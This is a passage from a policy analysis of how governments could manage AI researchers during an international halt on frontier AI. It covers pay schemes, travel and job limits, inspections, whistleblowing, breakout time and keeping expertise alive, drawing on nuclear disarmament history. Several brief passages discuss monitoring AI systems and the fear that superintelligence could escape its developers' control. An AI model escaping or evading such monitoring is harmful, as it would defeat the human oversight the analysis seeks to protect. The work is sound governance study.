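The figures in the right-hand column are too high for most conference attendees, many of whom are students or academics. They are more realistic for the first row, though they may be too low for the most sought-after people. Governments could mix the rates. Paying 500 people $1.28 million each and another 4,500 people $300,000 each would cost about $2 billion a year.

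Over thirty years, the $1.5 billion-a-year scheme would cost $45 billion at constant prices, or about half that if its members retired at an even rate and nobody replaced them. Wealthy countries could afford this. It would be harder to get each new government to keep paying to prevent a danger that nobody could see if the policy worked. The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv both lost important member countries while some specialists still needed support.

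An income of $300,000 would still be a large cut for many of the people who matter most. Much of their wealth is in company shares, which would probably fall sharply in a halt. But some researchers told Axios they expect their skills to be worth less as AI systems automate more of the work. For them, a guaranteed income for decades might compare well with a high salary that could disappear within a few years.

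### Whom should governments pay?

Article IX provides for penalties but no payments to researchers who comply. In their notes, Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre as evidence that incentives for specialists left unemployed by the treaty could complement penalties. They also cite Operation Paperclip, the American recruitment of German rocket engineers, as a precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well". That precedent fits a halt poorly because the engineers continued to build rockets.

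Paying all 70,000 conference attendees would waste most of the money, because many work on applications that would remain legal. It would be cheap to pay only the few hundred critical researchers, but that would leave out engineers who could help a secret project with practical problems. A sensible scheme might start with the technical staff of the leading companies and pay only those whose work had become illegal and who had not found a comparable job.

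Paying researchers according to how much harm they could do would give them a reason to exaggerate their abilities or hint that another country had made them an offer. Students might even learn prohibited methods to qualify for payment. A milder version of this problem arose in the former Soviet Union, where some of the American money meant for weapons scientists went to people who claimed no weapons experience.

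Governments could pay only people who had done the relevant work before the treaty negotiations became public, which would remove much of the incentive to take it up for the money. They could check claims against payroll records and lists of authors more easily than the American auditors could, since Russia refused to give the auditors CVs. A published pay scale would prevent individual bargaining. The scheme could also pay for useful work, such as safety research or teaching, so that the money looked less like a ransom.

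A cut-off date would exclude people who became capable later, including some who taught themselves from old papers. Payments for useful work would exclude people who didn't want the work on offer. An official who could withdraw money without a hearing from anyone who broke the rules would have great power over the recipients, so a court should probably make that decision.

Taxpayers might also resent paying large sums to people who were already rich and had helped create the danger. Companies could pay part of the bill through a levy on sales of existing AI services. Lower payments would be more popular, but would make it easier for a foreign government or secret project to outbid them.

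### Should some jobs be off limits?

The draft treaty bans certain research but does not bar anyone from an occupation. Governments could go further and bar former frontier researchers from, for example, designing AI chips or working for any organisation in a country outside the treaty. Such rules would be easier to apply than a ban on ideas, because inspectors can usually find out where someone works more easily than what they are thinking about.

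A broad job ban would undermine redirection, however. Hospitals, safety institutes and inspectorates would lose their most qualified applicants if nobody who had worked on a frontier model could do any machine learning. A narrower ban on working with unmonitored clusters or for employers outside the treaty would leave researchers far more options. The Allies took a similar approach in Germany, where past work on weapons was not in itself grounds for dismissal.

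The ban could also have a time limit. A researcher's detailed knowledge of their company's unpublished methods would matter most in the early years, before rivals rediscovered those methods or the researcher forgot them. This knowledge would lose value more slowly during a halt than it does now, so a limit of a year or two, like those in employment contracts, would probably be too short.

### Limits on travel

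China has already restricted the travel of some AI staff, to protect its technology rather than to slow AI. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. The reports rely mostly on anonymous sources.

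In September the authorities extended the rules to some families, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to the families of everyone already restricted. The government plans to add more people over time.

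China also has formal rules, which took effect on 15 September. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the government can stop citizens from leaving if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology. It can also bar people who do something illegal abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the authorities could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

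Nobody has yet measured whether China's travel restrictions on AI talent keep knowledge in the country. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests that they could have the opposite effect, and Bloomberg points out that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying and leaving early in their careers. Chinese researchers already in the United States also have a new reason not to return, since they might be unable to leave again.

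Travel limits could make it harder for countries outside the treaty to recruit researchers, as Argentina and India recruited Kurt Tank. But researchers could still advise foreign projects from home, so travel limits would solve only part of the problem. They would be most useful against the transfer of tacit knowledge, which people usually pass on by working together.

Travel limits would also conflict with Article X of the draft, which requires countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. The article lists "restriction of movement" as a form of retaliation that countries must prevent. An employee who discovered a secret government project could hardly use these protections if that government held their passport and decided whether their children could travel.

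A less restrictive rule might require only the few hundred most critical people to give notice before travelling to countries outside the treaty. They would not need permission, and a government that wanted to stop a trip would have to persuade a judge. This would prevent fewer departures but leave an escape route for people with something to report.

### Who would check on researchers?

Article IX would require each country to set up a domestic agency, or give an existing one the necessary powers. Its staff would get to know researchers and organisations working near the boundary of restricted research and explain the rules to them. The agency would also impose penalties and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. These roles could conflict, because a researcher who stumbled on a prohibited method would be more willing to report it to someone who could not prosecute them.

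Penalties would have to match the severity of the violation and be large enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might even consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Countries would not have to trust each other's agencies. The treaty's Research Controls division would develop international checks, for which Article IX gives three main possibilities:

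- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in adjacent areas, with the person's home government watching for misconduct.
- The division could monitor where these people are employed.
- The United States and China could place permanent auditors in selected organisations, including former AI research companies.

Interviewing the smaller groups would be manageable. If one official could conduct 200 interviews a year, annual interviews with 5,000 people would require 25 officials, and 70,000 would require 350. Having a representative of the interviewee's own government in the room is harder to assess. It would protect people from bullying by foreign officials, but few would describe their government's secret project in front of its representative.

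Monitoring employment would mainly show whether specialists had moved somewhere unexpected. Scher and colleagues again cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent, but its auditors could not ask what scientists did outside their grant-funded work, and Article IX would need to go further. For chip designers and manufacturers, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead of a million employees, because a small group could not make advanced chips without the rest of the industry.

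### Which checks are ready?

Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 ways to increase confidence that nobody is doing prohibited research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of known chips, and three at preventing the spread of methods and capable AI systems. The following ones deal most directly with people:

| Check | Existing model | How ready it is |
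|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Rewards for reporting financial fraud in the United States | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors' right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Ready |
| Signed statements from several employees that no prohibited research is happening | Executives' personal certification of company accounts | Ready and cheap, but weak against a capable violator |
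| Resident auditors | Inspectors at US nuclear power plants since 1978 | Established elsewhere, but intrusive |
| Monitoring software on work computers | Company and government security software | Common, but outside inspectors have not overseen it |
| Automatic review of research code | Tools that look for bugs and security flaws | Needs development |
| Lie detectors | Screening of CIA and NSA staff | Unreliable |

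Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most useful ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, the best methods would be automated reviews of code and of what people ask AI systems to do. These reviews could protect privacy by passing only suspicious cases to a person, but inspectors would need to be sure the software had processed everything relevant and classified it correctly.

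Article X would protect researchers, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else who gave credible information about a violation in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. Employers could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, and countries would have to prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution and other retaliation. People could report through secure channels, anonymously if they wished.

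Researchers who reported violations might also receive money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That formula would work for reports about a company that could pay a fine. A secret government project might never pay one, so the treaty organisation would need its own fund and a fixed scale of rewards.

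The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99^n for n people, which is 87% for 200 people and 18% for 20. The 1% is invented, and people who work together do not decide independently, but whistleblowing is clearly a much better safeguard against large projects than small ones.

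A weakness of screening is that it could flag far more innocent people than violators, because almost everyone screened would be innocent. Suppose the authorities tested 70,000 people, of whom 70 were doing prohibited research. If the test caught 80% of violators and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would flag 56 violators and 6,993 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of those flagged would be violators. Scher thinks even a weak signal from a lie detector could prompt further investigation. But investigating nearly 7,000 innocent people would be expensive, and many of them could lose their jobs.

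Smaller changes in how organisations work might achieve more than lie detectors. Scher suggests training researchers in the rules and in how to report violations, keeping records that inspectors can request, and having national leaders declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Such a declaration could help an employee refuse an order or justify reporting one, though it would not make violators confess.

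The checks also need to fit the likely violator. A known company can accept auditors and open its records, but a secret state project will do neither, so finding it depends on intelligence gathering and informants. Academics working alone may publish their results out of conviction, and inspectors could then find them by reading what they publish. Scher remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

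### Objections to controlling people

Many of those affected would have done nothing wrong in choosing their careers. A halt would make their main skill illegal to use, and might limit their movements and subject them to interviews for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible and that inspectors should use non-invasive methods. This reply is more convincing for the few thousand people at the leading companies than for those in "adjacent areas", because that phrase could cover a large part of computer science.

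Governments could also use the system to persecute people. A list of AI experts, with their jobs and contacts, would help an official looking for dissidents. It would also help foreign recruiters, so it could spread the skills it was meant to contain. Scher names political repression and excessive surveillance among the risks of these methods, and says some would need extremely careful safeguards. Whistleblower schemes pose little of this risk because they leave most people alone.

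Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that continuing to build superintelligence would threaten freedom much more. A private company would probably develop it with little public oversight, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They propose limiting abuse through international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

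Someone who accepts this comparison could still reject particular checks. If superintelligence threatens freedom, that may justify a halt, but it doesn't show that the halt needs lie detectors or control over children's travel. Each measure should prevent enough violations to justify the harm it does. Transparency might also be difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. They acknowledge that this rule can keep information even from the agencies' overseers.

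Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer of these objections. Scher notes that intensive surveillance is easier to justify, legally and morally, for an AI model than for a person. As AI systems take over more research, the authorities could concentrate on what those systems do on monitored chips and question fewer people. They would still need to find the chips they did not know about.

Harsh treatment could also make the halt less secure. A researcher who has lost a career, a passport and most of their wealth has less to lose by joining a secret project, and colleagues who think the rules unjust may not report it. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so making prohibited research socially unacceptable would prevent much of it. This seems plausible, and few former Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to the countries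 the West feared, even after their pay collapsed. But those scientists mostly blamed an economic crisis, whereas AI researchers would know which governments had ended their careers.

### Would researchers agree to stop?

Some researchers already want AI development to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI employees, acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes two signatories at OpenAI with much stronger views. Leo Gao compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

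Anthropic also called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording of the statement. This support from company leaders made it safer for employees to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would accept a personal sacrifice. Supporting tools that could slow AI is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to give up frontier research for decades.

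Under a proposal published online in 2026, individual researchers would pledge to stop work on more capable AI for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the leading companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. The author took the idea partly from the mirror life moratorium. He or she proposed to start with a survey of what conditions researchers would accept, and hoped somebody else would run the project.

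The condition addresses the problem described in *Pacing the Frontier*, because nobody would have to stop until others did. But people who walked out could still lose their jobs, and a foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. Researchers in China might face much worse consequences than losing a job. If they or the staff of any American company did not join, their companies could catch up while the others stopped.

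Governments planning a halt could learn from such a survey even if nobody ever walked out. Researchers could say what income they would accept, which jobs they would move to and which checks they would tolerate, before anyone had a grievance about these terms. Governments would need to interpret the results with some caution, because the pledge would last only months and most participants would expect to return to the same work.

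## How much expertise should a halt keep alive?

If nobody remembered how to build frontier AI, cheating on a halt would be slower and harder. But inspectors need that knowledge to recognise violations, and safety researchers need much of it to make progress. Somebody may also restart development one day, and novices working from old papers could be more dangerous than the experts who had stopped. Retention, which means keeping specialists employed and in practice under supervision, would help with all of this, but it would also make it easier for a country to break out of the agreement.

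### Skill and the time to respond

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group starting to build superintelligence and succeeding. They considered lengthening it by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful chips. Letting skill die out would also lengthen breakout time, and it would also have drawbacks.

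Once other governments notice a violation, they have only the rest of the breakout time to respond. Suppose a country without experienced researchers would need six years to break out, and inspectors who had also lost their skill would take four years to notice. Other governments would have two years to respond. If every country kept an expert team, breakout might take two years and detection one, leaving one year. If only the inspectors kept their skill, breakout might take five years and detection one, leaving four. These figures are invented, but they suggest that who keeps the skill matters as well as how much of it survives.

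Downloaded AI models weaken the case for letting expertise fade, because a violator could get some of the missing skill from them. Inspectors could consult the same models but would struggle to tell when the advice was wrong, whereas a violator could find out by trying it.

Inspectors need less expertise where the rules leave little to judgement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, would have made all national or private uranium mining illegal, so an inspector who found a mine would not have had to work out what the uranium was for. The draft treaty's rule on large unmonitored clusters works similarly, but its research rules require somebody to judge what a new method could do.

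### Could the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

The 1946 plan would have put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority, but the authority could not have defended them against their host countries. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) explains that the planners therefore wanted to spread similar plants among the main powers. A government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same and catch up.

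In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American writer Jonathan Schell applied this idea to a world without nuclear weapons. He thought nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build them, so he proposed letting countries keep a defined, regulated ability to rebuild. He called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". A country that broke the agreement would gain little, because its rivals would rearm too.

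Michael Mazarr developed a version with much shorter delays in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and a book he edited in 1997. Countries would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, but keep the parts. They could then reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

The main objection to these arrangements is that they encourage countries to race to rebuild. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, expected countries to keep plans to rearm quickly and to attack each other's nuclear facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and whoever rebuilt first might strike before the others were ready. Herman Kahn, another strategist, pointed out that a small hidden stock of weapons matters far more when nobody else has any. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that only finished weapons deter, and that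 countries would constantly worry about falling behind in their ability to rebuild.

Some supporters of disarmament disliked the idea for a different reason. In a review of *The Abolition*, McFarlane (1984) objected that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence. Harald Müller, a German specialist in arms control, warned that virtual arsenals would preserve "arsenal-keepers", institutions with an interest in preventing final abolition.

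Mazarr replied that countries were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts this would be enough, because a country that finished first would have a strong reason to attack unless its rival's rebuilding facilities could survive an attack. Schell himself later accepted in *The Power of Abolition* that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear weapons.

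Deterrence of this kind would probably work even worse for AI. Two nuclear-armed rivals can deter each other. But if superintelligence would escape its developers' control, as supporters of a halt fear, a second project would only add to the danger. If the developers could control it, the first to succeed might gain a decisive advantage before anyone caught up. The ability to restart might discourage a country from secretly building a slightly better system for economic gain, since its rivals could soon match it, but they would end the halt by doing so.

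### Can a country stay ready to restart?

Schell and Mazarr wanted disarmed countries to be able to rebuild. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) asks how to make rebuilding as difficult as possible. Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons programme as a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that people must constantly work to hold together. The meanings include beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether having them is acceptable. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the connections between these parts break and the parts disappear.

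Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, people stop making or using something but everything else stays in place, so they can easily start again. In strong decline, so many of the people, materials and organisations have gone that restarting is very difficult. He accepts that nobody can guarantee permanent disarmament. A sufficiently determined country could probably rebuild, so the practical aim is to make rebuilding hard enough.

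He also doubts that a disarmed country could stay ready to rebuild for long, and his best evidence is American nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and a presidential order the following year required it to be able to resume within two to three years. A 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet that deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. A retired Los Alamos official said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Readiness declined even though the country still had thousands of warheads and well-funded weapons laboratories.

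Countries would also forget at different speeds. Ford reports that some disarmament advocates welcome the prospect of nuclear powers accidentally forgetting how to rebuild their weapons. He objects that a country which remembered longer than its rivals could gain a monopoly. A dictatorship might order specialists to stay in their jobs, while a country that relied on the labour market would have to attract them to work on weapons it was not building. In an AI halt led by the United States and China, each government would probably suspect the other of forgetting more slowly.

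Under the draft AI treaty, the field would probably undergo only weak decline. Factories would keep making AI chips, companies would keep running existing models, and engineers could still train medium-sized ones under monitoring. The frontier teams would break up, and frontier research might come to seem shameful, but most of the materials and many of the competencies would remain.

A strong decline in expertise would also require stopping much of the work that a halt permits. Ritchie notes a similar problem in Britain, where the nuclear weapons programme is closely connected to civil nuclear power. Most supporters of a halt want people to keep using AI, so they cannot rely on the world forgetting how to build it.

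### How long would the original researchers last?

Suppose frontier researchers are between 25 and 45 when the halt begins, evenly spread across those ages, and work until they are 65. The oldest reach retirement in year 20 and the youngest in year 40. Between those dates, the share still working after t years is (40 − t) / 20. The table applies this to 5,000 people, the estimate by Scher and colleagues of the technical staff at leading AI companies:

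| Years since the halt began | Share still working | People still working | Their ages when the halt began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 5,000 | 25 to 45 |
| 25 | 75% | 3,750 | 25 to 40 |
| 30 | 50% | 2,500 | 25 to 35 |
| 35 | 25% | 1,250 | 25 to 30 |
| 40 | 0% | 0 | – |

The most experienced people leave first, so these numbers overstate how much expertise would remain. If frontier AI took ten years to master, as weapons design did, and everyone started at 25, all the researchers who were fully experienced when the halt began would have retired by year 30. The 2,500 still working would have been relatively junior when they last did frontier work. The field is young, so people can probably master it faster than that, but the senior people would still leave first.

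In this example, nobody would retire during a ten-year halt. The authorities could expect people to forget little, so they would mainly have to stop capable people from restarting the work. After twenty years the whole group would still be available, though nobody would have worked at the frontier for two decades. After thirty years, half would remain. After fifty years or more, nobody still working would remember the field from before the halt, so any skill people still had would have to come from teaching.

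Teaching can preserve skill for much longer than one career. Someone who began training at 25 in year 35 of the halt could work until year 75 and teach others before retiring. This would also take few people, since a staff of 200 with forty-year careers would need only five recruits a year. But the most senior researchers could give a full ten-year apprenticeship only if it began by year ten, long before a shortage was visible.

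It would be harder to give the apprentices something to practise on. American weapons designers interviewed by Ford said that "you've got to do it" to learn it. Buffett (2013) reports in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* that new American warhead designs needed an average of six explosive tests each. If apprentices never trained a large model, they could learn only what their teachers remembered, and they would pass their teachers' mistakes on to their own apprentices.

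Apprentices could practise by retraining models that existed before the halt. This would give them real faults to fix and known results to compare with, without making AI more capable. The draft treaty would need an exception for this, because some of those runs would exceed 10^24 FLOP and the draft forbids teaching prohibited research. The training would also preserve the skills a violator needs, so only a few people should do it.

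Recruiting even five people a year might be difficult. Buffett reports that when Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, the number of nuclear science students fell dramatically, and regulators ran short of expertise they would need until the last plant closed. Young researchers might be equally reluctant to spend ten years learning a craft they could never use freely.

### Who would keep the knowledge?

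Governments could let machine learning expertise disappear, entrust it to a small international staff, keep it in national teams, or store records without keeping any active practitioners.

| Design | Who guards the knowledge | Who trains successors | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No custodians | Nobody | Nobody | The last specialists retire |
| Small international staff | An international body | Its senior members | The staff joins a monitored development project, or governments dissolve it |
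| National teams | Each government | Each country's laboratories | Governments agree to close them together |
| Sealed archives | Guards, who need no expertise | Nobody | Governments jointly open or destroy them |

**No custodians.** Having no custodians is the cheapest option and avoids paying anyone to stay good at forbidden work. But honest countries would lose the most expertise, because a government planning to cheat could keep a secret team. By year 40, no inspector or alignment researcher would ever have seen a frontier training run. The option makes most sense if people never intend to restart, or if chip controls work so well that inspectors rarely need to judge research.

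**A small international staff.** The Acheson-Lilienthal plan is the closest model. It left most research to individual countries but reserved research on atomic explosives for an international authority. The planners thought only the "best informed agency" could tell where dangerous work began, and they wanted the authority to be the first to learn of any discovery that changed that boundary. Some of the authority's researchers would also have worked as inspectors. The planners expected this to make it easier to recruit well-qualified people, who were hard to attract to a body that only inspected.

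The report accepted that the United States, which had the lead, would eventually have to share its knowledge and practical skill with the international agency. AI companies would similarly have to teach their methods to a staff that included foreign citizens, who could take the knowledge home. The host government could also seize the laboratory. Dividing the staff between several countries would reduce that risk but create more places to guard.

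An AI authority should probably copy the 1946 plan only in part, because a stolen training method would be more useful to a thief than a stolen idea about explosives. Having the staff repeat old work and examine methods that others reported would be safer than having them search for new ones. They might miss a danger that an active research group would have found, but they would not create new secrets that could be stolen.

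**National teams.** Governments would trust their own experts more than an international body's. Those experts could also help them understand what other countries were doing, an argument Ford sums up as "set a thief to catch a thief". China and the United States might therefore insist on having their own teams.

National teams would also give a country the shortest breakout time, and inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a team was staying in practice or restarting development. Ford describes how distrust could grow in a disarmed world. Countries that distrusted the inspections would prepare more thoroughly to rebuild their weapons, which would make inspection harder and increase the distrust.

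A standing team would still not guarantee a quick restart. The United States kept its weapons laboratories open after it closed its factory for plutonium bomb cores in 1989, but Los Alamos did not deliver a new core until 2003, and that core passed its quality review only in 2007.

**Sealed archives.** An archive could hold unpublished papers, code, training logs, data and model weights. Its guards would not need to understand the contents, and governments could divide the keys so that nobody could open it alone. The archive would mainly preserve company secrets, since copies of published work would exist elsewhere. It would lack anything nobody thought to record, and future users would need suitable chips and software. Including a trained model that could do research would make up for some of the missing skill, but it would also make the archive much more attractive to thieves. The only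 good way to check that an archive was usable would be to have people try it, which would give them some of the skill the archive was meant to replace.

Archives might be enough for a halt of up to about twenty years, because most of the original researchers would still be available to explain them. A longer halt would probably need a small international staff as well, to advise inspectors, work with safety researchers and train successors. A few hundred people would be far too few to restaff the frontier companies, but enough to teach others if governments decided to restart. National governments could send observers instead of keeping full teams of their own.

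Governments should decide how the arrangement ends before they create it, which the United States failed to do with its programme for former Soviet weapons scientists. They could cap the number of staff and require a vote every ten years to renew the arrangement. Müller's warning about arsenal-keepers applies here in two ways. Custodians might want the halt to end so that they could use their skills, or to continue because their jobs depended on it. Governments should ask for their advice, because they would know more than anyone about the technical risks of restarting, but should not give them a vote.
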